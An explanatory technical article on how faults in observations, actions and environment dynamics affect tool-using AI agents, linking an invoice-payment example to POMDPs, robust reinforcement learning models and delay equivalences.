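# Observation, Action and Environment Faults in AI Agents: How They Differ and What Each Teaches

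## Where can a fault enter an agent's loop?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as searching databases, sending messages, editing files and making payments. A fault is a disturbance somewhere between the model and the world it works on, and it can enter in three places. The agent may read something false or incomplete. The call that reaches a service may differ from the one the model wrote. Or the service may receive the right call but respond abnormally. Where the fault enters determines what the agent can still rely on. Researchers introduce such faults deliberately to test and train agents.

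### How a tool-using model works

A language model on its own only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Most of that other code is the harness, the software between the model and its tools. Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains that the harness builds each request to the model, runs the tools the model asks for, stores the conversation and recovers from failures.

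Suppose a company tells its agent to pay invoice 4417, for 1,200 euros, if the account covers it. The account holds 5,000 euros. The harness sends the model this instruction and a list of tools, including one that reports the balance and one that pays an invoice. The model writes a call to the balance tool, and the harness passes it to the bank's service. These messages can follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call contains the tool's name and arguments, and the response contains content, usually text, and can include an error flag. The service looks up the account and returns "Balance: 5,000 euros". The harness adds this text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes a second call to pay the 1,200 euros for invoice 4417. The service executes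 it. The balance falls to 3,800 euros, the invoice changes from open to paid, and the service returns a confirmation as text.

The model has no direct access to the bank account. It receives only a description of each tool and whatever text the harness returns. In Anthropic's description of the loop, every new request contains the original messages, the model's earlier reply and the tool results, so a wrong balance from the first call is still there when the model writes the tenth. Some harnesses replace old conversation with a summary once it grows too long for the model's context, the text it can process at once, but the summary can also contain the wrong balance.

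### The same loop as a POMDP

In decision theory, the standard model of an agent that acts on a world it cannot see directly is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. The notation below comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how to train agents by reward so that they withstand disturbances. A POMDP has six parts.

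| Part | Meaning | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | the true balance, the status of the invoice, the health of the bank's servers |
| A | the actions open to the agent | calls: a tool's name plus its arguments |
| T(s₊ \| s, a) | the probability of next state s₊ after action a in state s | what the bank normally does with a payment call |
| R | the reward | for example 1 if the bank has paid the invoice exactly once, otherwise 0 |
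| X | the possible observations | texts that the harness can return |
| O(x \| s) | the probability of observing x in state s | how the bank's records turn into text |

A reply depends on the question as well as the account, so the state must include the response waiting to be delivered. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of disturbances in tool use, defines the hidden state more broadly, to include the user's underlying intent, the actual implementation of every tool and the running condition of every service. The agent chooses its next action from the history of observations and actions, which for a language model is the prompt.

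Each turn of the loop starts with the world in state s. The agent reads x, which O produces from s, and issues action a. The world then moves to s₊ according to T, and the next turn starts from there.

### Three channels

A channel is a place in this loop where a fault can enter. The simplest way to define each channel is by what remains true when a fault enters there.

In an observation fault, the service executes the call that the model issued and the environment's state is what it should be, but the text that the agent reads is wrong, incomplete or missing.

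In an action fault, something drops, alters, delays or duplicates the agent's call on its way to the service, so what the service executes differs from what the agent issued. The service itself works normally and handles any call it receives as usual.

In a dynamics fault, the environment receives the call as issued but responds abnormally. The intended effect may not happen, or may happen only in part, or the state may change by itself. In the table's notation, an observation fault replaces x with some x′, an action fault replaces a with some a′, and a dynamics fault replaces the rule T.

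Two kinds of problem fall outside these three classes of fault. If the model writes 12,000 euros where the invoice has 1,200, the agent has made a mistake, but the loop has worked correctly. If the bank refuses a payment because the account holds too little, the refusal belongs to T, as part of how the world normally responds. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which injects faults into simulated services, reports such genuine authentication and balance errors even in runs without an injected fault.

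The channels also differ in how harm spreads. Schott and colleagues point out that an altered observation does not affect the true state, so it changes the future only if it changes what the agent decides. Altered dynamics change the next state directly, and everything after it, regardless of how the agent interprets the change. They classify a perturbed action as altered dynamics because the issued action no longer has its normal outcome. A separate category is still useful for tool-using agents because the issued call and the executed call can leave separate records, one in the harness's transcript and one in the service's log, and anyone with access to both can compare them.

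Engineers who build controllers for machines and chemical plants made much the same division long before language-model agents existed. The control paper *Disturbance decoupled functional observers for fault estimation in nonlinear systems* (2023) distinguishes sensor faults, actuator faults and component faults. A sensor may read too high by a constant amount, drift or freeze. Actuators carry out the controller's commands, and their faults include a valve that sticks or a motor that has lost some of its force. Component faults occur in the plant's own equipment and can change the dynamics of the process, so they are also called process faults. Sensor, actuator and process faults correspond to faults in observation, action and dynamics, respectively.

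### Five faults in one payment

A fault can occur at any stage of processing the invoice. The table shows the account's true state after each fault, next to the text the agent reads.

| What goes wrong | True balance | Invoice | What the agent reads | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The balance query returns a wrong figure | 5,000 | open | "Balance: 500 euros" | observation |
| The payment request gets lost on the way | 5,000 | open | a timeout | action |
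| The amount changes on the way | 4,988 | open, 12 euros paid | "Payment executed" | action |
| The bank accepts the payment and never books it | 5,000 | open | "Payment accepted" | dynamics |
| The bank books the payment and its response gets lost | 3,800 | paid | a timeout | observation |

In the first case, the agent will probably report that the account cannot cover the invoice. No money has moved, and checking the balance again may be enough to correct the error. The altered amount could come from software that fails to convert euros into cents, so that a payment of 1,200 euros reaches the bank as 1,200 cents and the bank correctly pays 12 euros. In the fourth case, the bank received the right request and truthfully acknowledged it, but the job that should have booked the payment crashed overnight.

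The lost request and the unbooked payment leave the account in the same condition. They differ in whether the call arrived, so the definition needs a fixed point of arrival, and the natural one is where the call enters the service. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, note that a booking call is a single operation for the caller, but for the provider it is a workflow of further operations that the caller does not see. A request that disappears between two of the bank's own servers has already arrived, so it counts as a dynamics fault for the agent, although an engineer inside the bank might describe it as a lost call. One incident can also involve two channels. If the bank had answered "Payment booked" without booking anything, the agent would face both a dynamics fault and a false observation.

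### Why a timeout does not reveal its channel

Two of the five faults show the agent the same text, although the accounts behind them differ by 1,200 euros. A timeout means only that the harness received no answer within the time limit. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built this ambiguity into LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services. The agent received byte-identical text in three versions of a timeout: the service never executed the request, the service executed it but the response was lost, or the request was still on its way and took effect 90 simulated seconds later.

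Li calls this observation equivalence. Two hidden outcomes are equivalent for a given response if both produce that response with the same probability, and if every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. For the invoice, checking the balance after the timeout would normally distinguish a booked payment (3,800 euros) from one that never happened (5,000 euros). It would not distinguish a payment that never happened from one still on its way, because the balance is 5,000 euros in both cases until the late payment is booked.

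Knowing whether the payment happened also doesn't show which channel the fault entered through. A service may fail to execute a payment because the network dropped the request, which is an action fault, or because the service crashed after receiving it, which is a dynamics fault. Similarly, a late payment may have been delayed in the network or in the bank's queue. Trofimov and Novikov, whose examples also include an invoice payment, distinguish what happened in the world from what the software around the agent has observed. In their model, "unknown" describes the state of that software, since the payment itself either took place or did not. When the outcome is unknown, an agent that pays again may pay twice, and one that assumes success may leave the invoice unpaid.

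A timeout does not always indicate a fault. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use a computer's command line in *RECEIPT*. They found 81 commands in the logs of six software developers that the harness had ended at a time limit. Two annotators agreed that 27 of these were loops the agent had written to wait for a build, an automated test run or a background job. Harnesses also differ in what they do at the limit. After 120 seconds, the coding agent OpenCode sends a command a signal to terminate, while its competitor Claude Code moves it to the background, where it may still finish after the agent has moved on.

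Control engineers distinguish between detecting a fault and isolating it. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) defines detection as deciding whether any fault is present and isolation as deciding which one it is, and describes isolation as significantly more difficult. A timeout helps an agent detect a fault but hardly helps it identify which fault occurred.

Published labels need some care for the same reason. AgentRobustBench classifies timeouts as "transition" faults, after the T of the POMDP, but in its timeout test the harness intercepts the model's first tool call and returns an error message in place of the real result. The call never reaches a tool, so by the definitions above this is a dropped call, which is an action fault. The benchmark's own "action" category instead covers misleading extra tools in the list the model chooses from.

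### Loud or silent, transient or persistent

A fault in any channel can be loud, meaning the agent sees an explicit error, or silent, meaning it gets back something that looks normal. Kraishan, who writes "quiet" for silent, used three loud faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) and one quiet one. In the quiet fault, the call succeeds and the returned value keeps its type and shape, but its content is wrong. For example, a number may be off by 20 to 60 percent, or a list may be missing an element. The underlying state is exactly what it would be without the fault, so this is a pure observation fault.

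Silent faults occur in the other channels too. The payment of 12 euros is a silent action fault if the confirmation omits the amount, and the payment that the bank accepted but never booked is a silent dynamics fault. Yang and colleagues collected real cases by running commands that prompt for input before they act, with the input closed so that none could be given. Of 156 such commands, 18 ended with status 0, the code for success, without doing what they were supposed to do; one that should have cleaned up unused Docker data removed nothing. This looks like a dynamics fault because the command arrived as written but did not have its intended effect, though the harness's choice to close the input contributed.

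Whether a fault is loud depends partly on the harness. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle tool calls* gives a typical example in which a weather service is down and the harness returns the text of the connection error to the model with an error flag set to true. MCP's specification recommends that the harness pass on errors from the execution of a tool, such as a date in the past, because the model can correct them. It lets the harness choose whether to pass on errors in the protocol itself, such as a call to an unknown tool. *Errors*, a page in the documentation of MCP's own software kit, describes these protocol errors as responses that do not reach the model. If a harness withholds such an error and gives the model an empty result instead, the fault becomes silent.

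The second distinction is between transient faults, which can clear on a retry, and persistent faults, which return every time. LIMBO includes both a transient and a persistent version of HTTP 503, the error a web service returns when it is unavailable. The transient version includes a hint to retry later, and the agent should wait and try again. In the persistent version, the agent should stop and report the outage. Kraishan's faults occur once per run, after which the tools behave normally. ToolMaze, a benchmark that Kraishan discusses, combines the two distinctions by including transient and permanent forms of both explicit and implicit disturbances.

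A fault should be called persistent only if it recurs when the agent repeats the same call. If a service has renamed a parameter, for example, the old call fails every time, but a corrected call works immediately. Retrying can also be unsafe even when it clears the fault. If the bank made a payment but its response was lost, a second payment call may well return a confirmation, and the company will have paid invoice 4417 twice.

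## How does robust reinforcement learning model each channel?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning study how an agent should act when something interferes with its observations, its actions or the dynamics of its environment, and they have developed separate mathematical models for each. They work mostly with simulated robots and video games. The models offer different guarantees, and their assumptions suit sensors and motors better than tool calls.

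### The undisturbed problem

The starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose state the agent sees directly. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. The value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Values obey the Bellman equation:

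V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ₊ T(s₊ | s, a) [R(s, a, s₊) + γ V(s₊)]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy may take and the states that may follow. One can solve the equation by guessing V and repeatedly replacing the guess with the value of the right-hand side. One such update for a single state is called a Bellman backup. To find the best policy, one takes the maximum over actions instead of the average over π.

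A robust model adds an adversary, which picks the most harmful disturbance within stated limits. The agent then maximises its reward in that worst case. The adversary can represent an attacker or the worst noise a faulty sensor might produce.

### Observation: acting on a false state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. To the ordinary MDP they add a set B(s) for every state s, which lists the states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one of them, so ν(s) always lies in B(s). One step then runs as follows, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

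a ~ π(· | ν(s)), then s₊ ~ T(· | s, a)

The agent chooses its action based on the state it observes, but the next state depends on the true state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans a safe route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest adversary satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ₊ T(s₊ | s, a) [R(s, a, s₊) + γ V(s₊)]

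The adversary picks whichever allowed false state ŝ leaves the agent worst off. Only the policy takes ŝ as input, while the transition and reward still depend on the true state s. Repeated backups converge to the right values because finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is itself an ordinary MDP, in which the adversary's actions are the false states and its reward is the agent's loss.

Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary finite MDP always has a policy that is at least as good as every other policy in every state, and that policy doesn't need to randomise. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither property carries over to policies that use only the current observation. Their counterexample has three states in a ring and two actions, stay and move. The reward is 1 for moving in state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary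 may show any state in place of any other.

| Policy | Values of states 1, 2, 3 without an adversary | Values under the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The adversary shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. This makes every action of the ordinary MDP's best policy wrong, so that policy loses all its reward. The other three policies don't depend on the observation, so a false one can't lower their reward.

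No policy is best in every state. To match "always stay" in states 2 and 3, a policy must earn 100 there, so it has to stay whatever the adversary shows it. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns 0, while flipping a coin earns 50 there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classic definition of optimality probably doesn't suit this problem, and suggest studying policies that use the history of observations.

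They do give a bound on the damage. The value that a policy loses to the strongest adversary, in the state where it loses most, is at most

C · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with C = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

Here D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. The bound means that a policy can't lose much if its behaviour hardly changes when its reading changes. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, C is 19,802, while the values in the example never exceed 100, so the bound is informative there only if the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. In practice, Zhang and colleagues used it to guide training. They penalised policies for changing their actions when their readings were slightly perturbed, which made simulated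 robots much harder to mislead.

### Action: losing control of some steps

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two models of an agent that tries to take one action and ends up taking another. In both models, the agent sees the true state, and a number α between 0 and 1 represents the adversary's strength.

In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the adversary has its own policy π̄, and the environment executes an action drawn from the mixture

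(1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

The agent's action takes effect with probability 1 − α, and the adversary's action replaces it with probability α. Tessler and colleagues compare this to someone suddenly pushing a robot.

In the noisy action-robust MDP, the agent chooses a, the adversary chooses ā, and the environment executes

(1 − α) a + α ā

The adversary shifts every action slightly towards the one it prefers. The same expression can be written as a + α(ā − a), which is the agent's action plus a disturbance limited in size by α. This disturbance resembles a constant force, such as the weight of an extra load on the robot.

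The probabilistic model has a simple backup. Write Q(s, a) for the value of executing action a in state s and continuing from there, that is, Σₛ₊ T(s₊ | s, a) [R(s, a, s₊) + γ V(s₊)]. Then

V(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s, a) + α minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose invoice 4417 is open and the agent can make one of three calls. Paying the invoice ends the task with a reward of 10. Checking the balance earns no reward and leaves the invoice open. Paying the wrong supplier ends the task with a reward of −10. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1, and let the current estimate of V(open) be 8.

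- Paying the invoice is worth 10.
- Checking the balance is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.
- Paying the wrong supplier is worth −10.

The backup gives V(open) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. This equals the estimate, so the calculation has converged. Without an adversary, the open invoice would be worth 10.

If we remove the call that can pay the wrong supplier, the worst remaining call is a wasted balance check, and V(open) rises to about 9.9. An ordinary MDP gives 10 with or without the dangerous call, because it assumes a perfectly reliable agent, which would never make that call. The increase in the robust value measures how much value is lost by leaving the dangerous call available.

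The agent's choice and the adversary's choice appear in separate terms of this equation, so the agent can pick its best action without guessing what the adversary will do in the same step. The probabilistic model therefore always has a deterministic optimal policy, as Tessler and colleagues prove. The adversary affects the agent's decisions only through the values of later states.

In the noisy model, the agent may need to randomise. Suppose it makes a single decision, actions are numbers between −1 and 1, α is one half, and the reward is the square of the executed number. If the agent always plays some fixed a, the adversary can cancel it by playing −a, and the reward is 0. The adversary can't cancel both actions if the agent picks −1 or 1 by a coin toss, so the expected reward is then at least 0.25.

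Tessler and colleagues' algorithm for the probabilistic model alternates between finding the best agent against the current adversary and improving the adversary. It provably converges when the calculations are exact, but they treat it as a heuristic when using neural networks.

### Dynamics: planning for a set of possible worlds

The robust MDP goes back to Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and to work by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005. The agent sees the true state and its actions go through as issued, but it doesn't know exactly how the world will respond. It knows only that the transition function T belongs to an uncertainty set U. The objective is

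max over π of min over T in U of E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

where E is the expected value and t counts the steps. In words, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most in the least favourable world it considers possible. For a robot, U might contain the dynamics that follow from every plausible weight.

Computing this directly would mean checking every policy against every possible world. The usual shortcut is an assumption called rectangularity. Schott and colleagues define it as a set that factors into independent parts, one for each pair of state and action:

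U = the product of U(s, a) over all s and a

In words, the adversary can choose the worst response to each action in each state without regard to what it chose elsewhere. The worst case then splits into small problems, and the robust Bellman equation for the best policy is

V(s) = maxₐ min over T in U(s, a) of Σₛ₊ T(s₊ | s, a) [R(s, a, s₊) + γ V(s₊)]

In words, the agent picks the action whose worst plausible consequences are best.

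Suppose there are two ways to pay the open invoice. An instant payment normally succeeds with probability 0.95, but the probability may be as low as 0.60. A payment in the nightly batch normally succeeds with probability 0.90 and never drops below 0.80. Success earns 10 and ends the task, while failure earns nothing and leaves the invoice open. If γ is again 0.9 and the estimate of V(open) is 8, a failure is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

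| Method | Value under normal conditions | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Instant payment | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7.2 = 9.86 | 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 7.2 = 8.88 |
| Nightly batch | 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 7.2 = 9.72 | 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 7.2 = 9.44 |

The robust backup selects the batch and sets V(open) to 9.44, whereas an ordinary backup would select the instant payment. With further backups, V(open) settles at about 9.76, and the batch remains the better choice.

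Rectangularity can make the agent too pessimistic. If an outage can hit either the instant system or the batch system but never both, a rectangular set still includes the case where both are down. According to Tessler and colleagues, later work extended the approach to some sets that capture such dependencies. Schott and colleagues warn that if the set is extremely large, the policy eventually gives every action the same probability, because it has to cope equally well with any possible world.

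Pinto and colleagues took a more practical route in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Instead of writing down an uncertainty set, they trained a second agent to apply forces that disturb the first. If b is the force it chooses, the next state follows

s₊ ~ T(· | s, a, b)

and the second agent gains whatever reward the first one loses. In words, both agents act on the world at every step, and each learns to beat the other. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved the first agent's performance and its robustness to changes in mass and friction. Tessler and colleagues object that such methods need control over a simulator and come without theoretical guarantees.

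"Robust" doesn't always mean the same thing in papers on robust reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up to the work on SA-MDPs, warns against confusing robustness to altered transitions with robustness to false observations. A policy that performs well under worst-case transitions may still fail under ordinary ones when its observations are false.

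### Three disruptors in one loop

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, combined these models in a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, most of them in robotics and control. They add up to three disruptors to an MDP, one for each channel. A step runs in this order:

1. The environment produces the true state s and the reward r.
2. The observation disruptor turns them into s̃ = Dₛ(s) and r̃ = Dᵣ(r).
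3. The agent reads s̃ and r̃ and chooses a from π(· | s̃).
4. The action disruptor turns a into ã = Dₐ(a).
5. The environment disruptor sets the transition and reward functions currently in force, and the next state follows from T(· | s, ã).

The agent acts on a distorted reading of the state, the world receives a distorted version of the action the agent chose, and the world itself may have changed. The agent's score still depends on the true state and the executed action.

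Every channel supports random and adversarial disturbances. The environment disruptor can also change the robot itself, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or change the surroundings, such as the wind. A disruptor may act at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. In one variant, the adversary is a language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and gives the agent a false state.

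The distorted reward in step 2 does not correspond to any of the three channels. Schott and colleagues exclude reward alterations because an agent uses its reward function only during training. The invoice agent likewise receives no reward while it works.

Schott and colleagues describe disturbances as alterations φ to components of the original POMDP, Ω = (S, A, T, R, X, O). Altering only the observation function gives (S, A, T, R, X, φ_O(O)), and altering only the dynamics gives (S, A, φ_T(T), R, X, O).

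This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who argue that a POMDP can't describe their adversary. The two views are compatible because they concern adversaries that choose at different times. If the adversary's behaviour is fixed in advance, its false readings are just another observation function, which a POMDP already includes. But a POMDP can't express an adversary that picks the worst readings for whatever policy the agent adopts.

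Within the altered dynamics, Schott and colleagues distinguish four points at which the adversary can act. Each has an equivalent in the invoice task:

- It can change the action, as when 1,200 euros become 12 on the way to the bank.
- It can change the current state after the agent has decided, as when a colleague pays the invoice just before the agent's own payment arrives.
- It can change the transition itself, as when the bank accepts the payment and never books it.
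- It can change the next state before the agent decides again, as when the bank books the payment and then reverses it.

The timing of a state change determines what the agent can know. Schott and colleagues point out that if the current state changes after the agent decides, the agent has acted on a situation that no longer exists. If the next state changes, the agent can still see the result before its next decision. The colleague's payment therefore leads to a double payment even if everything the agent read was true when it arrived.

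### What a tool-using agent breaks

These models rely on assumptions that are reasonable for a walking robot but often fail for an agent that calls tools.

One assumption is that disturbances are small numerical changes. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary shift each normalised sensor reading of a hopping robot by at most 0.075, and each pixel of a video game by at most 1/255 of its range. Text has no comparable measure of size. "Balance: 500 euros" and "Balance: 5,000 euros" look almost the same but call for opposite decisions, and a timeout isn't close to any balance. B(s) could be a list of plausible false replies, but someone would have to write one for every tool.

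The noisy action model fails more completely, since no call lies halfway between paying an invoice and deleting it. The probabilistic model works better because it only swaps one action for another. But its adversary may choose the worst call available, perhaps one that empties the account, whereas real faults mostly drop, garble or repeat the agent's call. To represent these faults, a designer would have to restrict the replacements and add "do nothing" and "pay twice" to the action set.

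The SA-MDP results also assume a memoryless policy, one that depends only on the latest observation. A language model takes the whole conversation so far as input, so the proof that an optimal policy may not exist doesn't directly apply to it. The SA-MDP's adversary has no memory either, and it shows the same false state whenever the true state is the same. Checking the balance again would therefore return the same wrong figure, unless the state itself recorded the retry. The SA-MDP thus models persistent faults but leaves out transient ones. It also doesn't let the agent choose where to look, whereas the invoice agent can compare the balance with the list of recent payments.

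The robust MDP needs a known uncertainty set, and Tessler and colleagues note that it's often unclear where that set should come from. A robot's builder can weigh the robot and estimate a margin of error, but someone who connects an agent to an outside bank rarely knows how low the payment success rate might fall or which parameter the bank will rename next month. Rectangularity is also doubtful, because a single outage can disable many calls at once. Tessler and colleagues present their single number α as a way to avoid specifying a set, but acknowledge that it can't cover every kind of worst case.

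The action-robust and robust MDPs also let the agent see the true state after every step. If the adversary replaces the agent's action, the agent can see the consequences and correct them. The invoice agent does not see the true state of the account after a timeout.

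## Can one channel be rewritten as another?

In theory, a fault in one channel can often be rewritten as a fault in another. Every action fault has an equivalent change to the dynamics. A false reading has an equivalent action fault if the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless. A constant delay in what an agent reads is equivalent to the same delay in what it does. However, two faults that lower an agent's success rate equally can differ in how hard they are to defend against and in which checks would catch them.

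### Action faults as altered dynamics

Suppose a fault turns the issued action a into the executed action ã with probability N(ã | s, a), and the service responds to ã as usual. The probability of reaching state s₊ after the agent issues a is then

T′(s₊ | s, a) = Σ over ã of N(ã | s, a) T(s₊ | s, ã)

T′ averages the normal responses to all the actions that might replace a. It is an ordinary transition function, so the agent faces the same problem as one whose actions always arrive intact in a world that follows T′. If the network drops one payment call in ten and the bank books 95 percent of the calls it receives, then under T′ the bank books 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of the calls the agent sends. A reward that depends on the executed action must be averaged in the same way.

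The rewriting also works when the fault is adversarial. Tessler and colleagues prove that their probabilistic model, in which an adversary takes over with probability α, is a special case of the robust MDP. The uncertainty set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − α to the normal dynamics and weight α to the dynamics under some adversary's policy. The rewards mix in the same way. This set is rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation still applies.

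An environment fault can't always be rewritten as an action fault, because an action fault can only produce responses that some available action would normally produce. If a bank's database loses the record of invoice 4417, replacing the agent's call with a different one can't account for the missing record.

### A false reading as a different policy

Now suppose a memoryless agent with policy π reads ŝ in true state s with probability F(ŝ | s). It takes action a in that state with probability

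π′(a | s) = Σ over ŝ of F(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ)

This agent behaves exactly like one that reads every state correctly and follows π′. The false reading therefore acts like an action fault that replaces the agent's normal choice with one drawn from π′. That action fault is also a change to the dynamics, by the first derivation.

An observation fault can only be rewritten as a restricted kind of action fault, because the replacement action must be one the agent would take after some reading. If a policy always chooses "stay", no false reading can make the agent move, but an action fault can. The equivalent action fault also changes whenever the policy changes. The rewriting can therefore be used to evaluate a given policy, but it doesn't produce one fixed environment in which to search for a better policy.

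An attacker who faces a fixed policy doesn't have this problem, because finding the worst false readings is an ordinary MDP, as in the SA-MDP. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends this to an attacker who can also alter the state, the action and the reward. It splits each step of the original problem into four, one for each kind of alteration. If the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker leaves them alone, the attacker's MDP is only polynomially larger than the original. The attacker can then compute the most harmful attack efficiently, whichever channels it can alter.

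### Moving the reading into the state

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, argue in an appendix that state perturbation is a special case of transition perturbation. They write the next state as a prediction f plus random noise η, and the perturbed state as

f + η + β, with the size of β at most 1

They then treat the shift β as one more parameter of the dynamics, so uncertainty about the state becomes uncertainty about the transition function.

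The argument works for β as defined, a disturbance in the output of the dynamics model. An observation fault is different. If β lowers the balance to 500 euros, the bank refuses the payment, but a false reading of 500 euros doesn't cause a refusal.

One can repair the argument by writing the state as a pair (y, x), where y is the true condition of the account and x is the text waiting for the agent. A fault that corrupts the text then changes how the world produces x without changing y, so it is formally a change to T. But the agent still sees only x, so the result is a POMDP with altered dynamics, whereas the standard robust MDP assumes the agent sees the whole state.

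### Late readings and late actions

The best-known equivalence concerns delays. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed how to reduce an MDP with constant or random delays to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a dissertation, describes the construction for constant delays. The new state combines the last state the agent observed with all the actions it has chosen since then whose outcomes it hasn't yet seen:

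x = (s, a₁, …, a_Δ)

Here Δ is the length of the delay in steps. The construction is the same for observation and action delays, and the delays add up, so readings that arrive two steps late and actions that take effect three steps late amount to a single delay of five steps. The drawback is that each step of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions. With 10 states, 4 actions and a delay of five steps, there are 10 × 4⁵ = 10,240 augmented states.

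*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) proves a stronger result, which also covers several cooperating agents that see only part of the state. If the delay is two steps, for example, the question is what the agent knows when it chooses the action that takes effect at step 10.

- If its readings are late, it chooses at step 10. It has readings up to step 8 and remembers its actions up to step 9.
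- If its actions are late, it chooses at step 8. It has readings up to step 8 and knows which actions are already queued for steps 8 and 9.

The information is identical, so the same policy makes the same choice in both cases. The sequences of states, actions and observations therefore have the same probabilities, and any score computed from the rewards has the same distribution.

Whether a delay is labeled observation delay or action delay can be a matter of convention. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) counts an agent's computing time as observation delay, while *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* treats it as part of action delay.

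The proof requires that queued actions take effect in order, that agents not see each other's queues, and that both kinds of agent choose their first few actions from the same information. Real systems often violate the last condition, because a machine with late actions stands idle until the first command takes effect. Sintes and colleagues tested this with two agents on a grid, one of which had a three-step delay. Each step subtracted one point. The average final return was −1 with late readings and −4 with late actions and an idle start, a difference equal to the three lost steps.

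The two kinds of delay also affect learning differently. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimate of an action's value with the reward that follows. When actions take effect k steps late, the next reward belongs to an action the agent chose k steps earlier, so the algorithm credits the wrong choice. Sintes and colleagues fixed this by storing each choice until its own reward arrived. The two kinds of delay then produced matching learning curves, as long as the agents could not collide. When they could, the compact state (x above, kept separately by each agent) no longer contained enough information, and the curves diverged again. Late actions led to the better joint policy in that grid, though Sintes and colleagues caution that other environments may show the opposite.

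The equivalence can still be useful. Sintes and colleagues simulated two walking robots carrying a package together. They trained policies with late observations, then ran them unchanged with late actions, and the average return over 300 episodes fell only slightly.

The result is of limited help to the invoice agent. Sintes and colleagues assume that every delay is constant, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* found no work on observation or action delays whose length the agent doesn't know. After a timeout, the agent can't even tell whether the payment is late or lost.

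### What the rewriting loses

Suppose the wires for "left" and "right" may have been swapped when a machine was installed. This can be written as uncertain dynamics with two possible worlds, one normal and one with the commands reversed everywhere. An agent that sees the machine's position can send one command, watch which way the machine moves, and compensate from then on.

This set isn't rectangular, because a reversal in one state implies a reversal in all the others. A rectangular set would also include worlds where the commands are reversed in some positions and normal in others, so a test in one position would reveal nothing about the next. Keeping the exact set avoids this problem, but the robust Bellman equation is then no longer available as a shortcut. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker note that finding the best robust policy for an arbitrary uncertainty set is NP-hard. No known algorithm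 solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Observation faults differ because they can give a memoryless agent the same reading in several states. The agent then can't choose the best action for each state separately, as the counterexample with three states in a ring showed.

McMahan and colleagues show how much this matters for defence. In their model, the agent commits to a policy and the attacker responds with its best attack. If the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, because the agent has to solve a POMDP even against a single known attack.

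Without false readings, the problem becomes tractable if the environment is fully observable, the task has a fixed number of steps, and the same condition on rewards holds. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the attacker's best response to each action the agent might take, then selects the action that leaves the agent best off.

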